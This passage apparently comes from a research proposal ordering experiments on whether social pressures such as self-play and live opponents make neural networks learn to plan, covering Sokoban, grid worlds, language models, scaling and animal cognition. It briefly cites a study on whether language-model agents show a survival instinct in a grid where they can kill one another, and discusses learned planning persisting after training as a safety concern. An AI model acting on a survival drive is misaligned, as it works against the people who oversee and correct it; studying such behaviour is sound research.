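The full grid experiment should come second, although its computing time is manageable, and its pilot can run alongside the Sokoban work. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a network with memory trained by self-play at about 29,900 game steps per second on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, a 40-million-step run would take 22 minutes and all 450 runs about 167 hours, not much more than the earlier estimate of 125. Replicates add little time, because software such as *JaxMARL* (2023) can train many seeds in parallel on one device. If the pilot produces planners, the grid experiment should come first, because it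 varies both pressures and separates change from reciprocity.

Removing a pressure midway through training has to wait until one of these experiments has produced planners. The experimenter would then copy each trained network and continue training one copy with the pressure and one without it. The copy that keeps the pressure is essential, because without it the experimenter could mistake a decline that would have happened anyway for an effect of removing the pressure. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, the benefit from thinking steps declined slowly on medium-difficulty levels late in training, even though the training conditions hadn't changed. They suspect the network had learned better rules for when to think.

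If planning disappears, the experimenter should restore the pressure. A quick recovery would suggest that the network had stopped using the ability without losing it. If planning persisted instead, that would matter for safety, because developers could not remove it just by changing the later stages of training. Zaman and colleagues' cured hosts kept part of their complexity, but that complexity had evolved in their genomes and was not learned.

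### Language models and neuron costs

Adding replayed opponents to language-model training would help explain a large difference between self-play and training against a fixed opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained models on Kuhn Poker, the self-play model ended 10 points above the model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent, which averaged 33.4 per cent on the benchmarks, no better than before training. Replayed opponents don't adapt to the learner, so including them would show how much of the difference depends on that adaptation.

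But each run took about 25 hours on eight high-end GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours, more than the estimate for the entire grid experiment. Running live, replayed and frozen arms with 16 runs each, as in the earlier example of a 5-point gain, would take about 9,600 GPU-hours.

An arm with adaptive tasks would need even more resources. *SPADE* (2026) describes a possible method, in which one model designs environments for another to learn from. By the end of training, about a third of the environments were at a learnable difficulty. Their variety depended on basing them on existing text. They scored 0.68 on the paper's diversity measure with the text and 0.04 without it. An experimenter would therefore have to check the variety of the tasks as well as their difficulty.

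The measurements are also less directly related to planning. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trains linear probes to read an opponent's strategy from a language model's internal activity. Such probes could show whether live opponents improve the model's predictions of others, but not whether the model evaluates its own future actions.

The experiment that evolves networks whose neurons use energy comes last, because network size is weak evidence of planning and the result depends on how much energy each neuron uses. It can also be slow, even though the networks are tiny. Heesom-Green and colleagues' design uses up to 6 billion steps per run, 150 times as many as a grid run, because every generation has to train from scratch.

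Several things would change this order:

- If solitary Sokoban networks plan even with ten levels, there is no room for a second agent to encourage planning, and the grid should come first.
- A laboratory that already trains language models by self-play could add a replay arm at once, since it has the saved opponents and the live runs.
- For a biologist who mainly wants to explain brain size, the experiment with neuron costs should come first.

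### The pretraining problem

Before a language model plays its first game, it has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including negotiations, quarrels, detective stories and poker manuals. Even a physics textbook is written for a reader. Every experimental group therefore starts with heavy social influence, including the control group that trains without other agents.

Every arm starts from the same model, so a difference between arms can still show the effect of the additional training, but the result is harder to interpret. If opponents make no difference, the model may already have learned from text what it would have learned from them. If opponents help, they may have brought out an existing ability instead of creating a new one. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that reinforcement learning produces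 thinking only if the starting policy already contains useful sub-policies for thinking to trigger.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that how much a model gains from self-play depends heavily on the starting model. Self-play on the same games raised the average scores of three models with 8 billion weights by 10.1, 8.0 and 2.0 points. The model that gained least had already been trained to follow instructions, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the difference.

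Language models can also respond to the wording of a scenario. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents on a grid use energy to move, and can share energy, reproduce or kill one another. The instructions don't tell them to survive, but some versions say that the agent is a player in a simulation game. That sentence would mean nothing to a network trained from scratch on the grid, but it might affect a language model, so the experimenter has to vary such wording to find out how much it matters.

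*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) limits this problem by keeping the scenario description and the dynamics the same and changing only what is at stake for the agents. It fixed its hypothesis, analysis plan and sample size of 540 agents before the full experiment. One of its rules removes every agent if a shared store of materials stays empty, but the store can't stay empty because it always gains 30 units when it runs out. A language model that reads about such a rule in the scenario may still react to the threat, whereas an agent that learns only from experience would never encounter it.

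Training from scratch avoids these problems, which is a major reason to start with Sokoban and the grid. But the results apply less directly to current AI systems, most of which build on pretrained models.

A compromise is to control the pretraining too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this with synthetic reasoning problems. It finds that reinforcement learning can reliably carry skills over to a new context only if pretraining included some exposure to that context. A similar experiment could pretrain one model on synthetic text about objects and mazes, and another on text that also describes agents with conflicting goals. Each model would then train separately on games with opponents and on games without them. If opponents helped only the first model, this would suggest that social text can substitute for social training.

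### A scaling test

An effect in a small network matters for large-scale training only if it persists in larger networks and longer training runs. To check this, an experimenter could repeat the most important comparison with networks of 1, 10 and 100 million weights, trained for 70 million, 700 million and 7 billion steps. Taufeeque and colleagues' main Sokoban network, with 1.29 million weights, is close in size to the smallest of these.

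The effect of the pressure on the planning score could then be summarised as

effect = a + b log₁₀(weights) + c log₁₀(steps)

where b and c show how the effect changes with each tenfold increase. Suppose that, for the same number of steps, a live companion adds 12 points at 1 million weights, 9 at 10 million and 6 at 100 million. Then b is −3, and the effect would reach zero at 10 billion weights, about the size of the larger models that Liu and colleagues trained. If b were close to zero, there would be more reason to expect the effect in larger networks, though such a long extrapolation would still be risky.

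Training length needs a separate test because a pressure might only make planning appear sooner. If planning develops after 30 million steps with a companion and 60 million without one, the two groups will differ greatly at 50 million steps and perhaps not at all at 500 million.

The largest networks in this test would need roughly 10,000 times as much computing per run as the smallest. The experimenter should therefore use the smaller runs to predict the result for the largest networks, and write the prediction down before running those networks.

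The test levels must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 95.4 per cent of ordinary test levels after 100 million steps and 99.3 per cent after 2 billion, while its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose from 47.9 to 76.6 per cent.

The closest comparison for language models is encouraging but weak evidence. Liu and colleagues found that self-play improved an 8-billion-weight Qwen model about as much as a 4-billion-weight one. The comparison covers only a doubling in size, and it measures the total gain from self-play, not the part that depends on live opponents.

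### What the results could say about animals

Several pressures might each be enough to produce the same ability, so even if one produces it in a network, a different one may have produced it in primates.

Biologists could still use the results to decide what to look for. If live companions helped only in changing worlds, for example, biologists could check whether group size predicts cognitive ability more strongly in species whose food supply varies. The possible causes would still be correlated, as described earlier, but the prediction would be more specific than the claim that social life matters.

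The size of an effect is especially unlikely to carry over from artificial agents to animals. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) finds that language models playing human participants sometimes reproduce the direction of a behavioural effect, but reproduce its size much less reliably. Those models learned from human writing, while a small network trained on a grid has much less in common with a primate. A 12-point gain on the grid therefore can't be used to estimate how much social life contributed to primate intelligence.

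### The objection that the experiments are too artificial

A critic could argue that these experiments are too artificial to inform biology or AI development. Grid agents have no childhood, kin or culture, and the experimenter decides in advance what counts as food, a rival and success. A biologist may therefore learn only about the simulator, and an AI developer only about networks far smaller than any they would deploy, trained by methods they would not use. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) raises related concerns about using language-model agents as stand-ins for people.

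Experiments in simple worlds are useful because they test general arguments, which can fail even there. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' argument about diversity doesn't depend on the size of the network. If Sokoban networks planned just as often after training on ten levels as on 900,000, the argument would need an extra condition to explain why.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that when other agents learn, an agent needs to learn by predicting the future, and that it must also model itself because the others are trying to predict it. If learners with live companions did well but predicted them no better than learners with frozen companions did, this would suggest that ordinary trained networks can manage without the kind of prediction the theory calls for. It would not refute the mathematics, which concerns idealised agents.

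The experiments can show that a proposed mechanism works, or that it fails where its supporters would expect it to work. The critic is still right that they can't show what share of human intelligence came from social life, or how likely a particular commercial model is to contain a planner.
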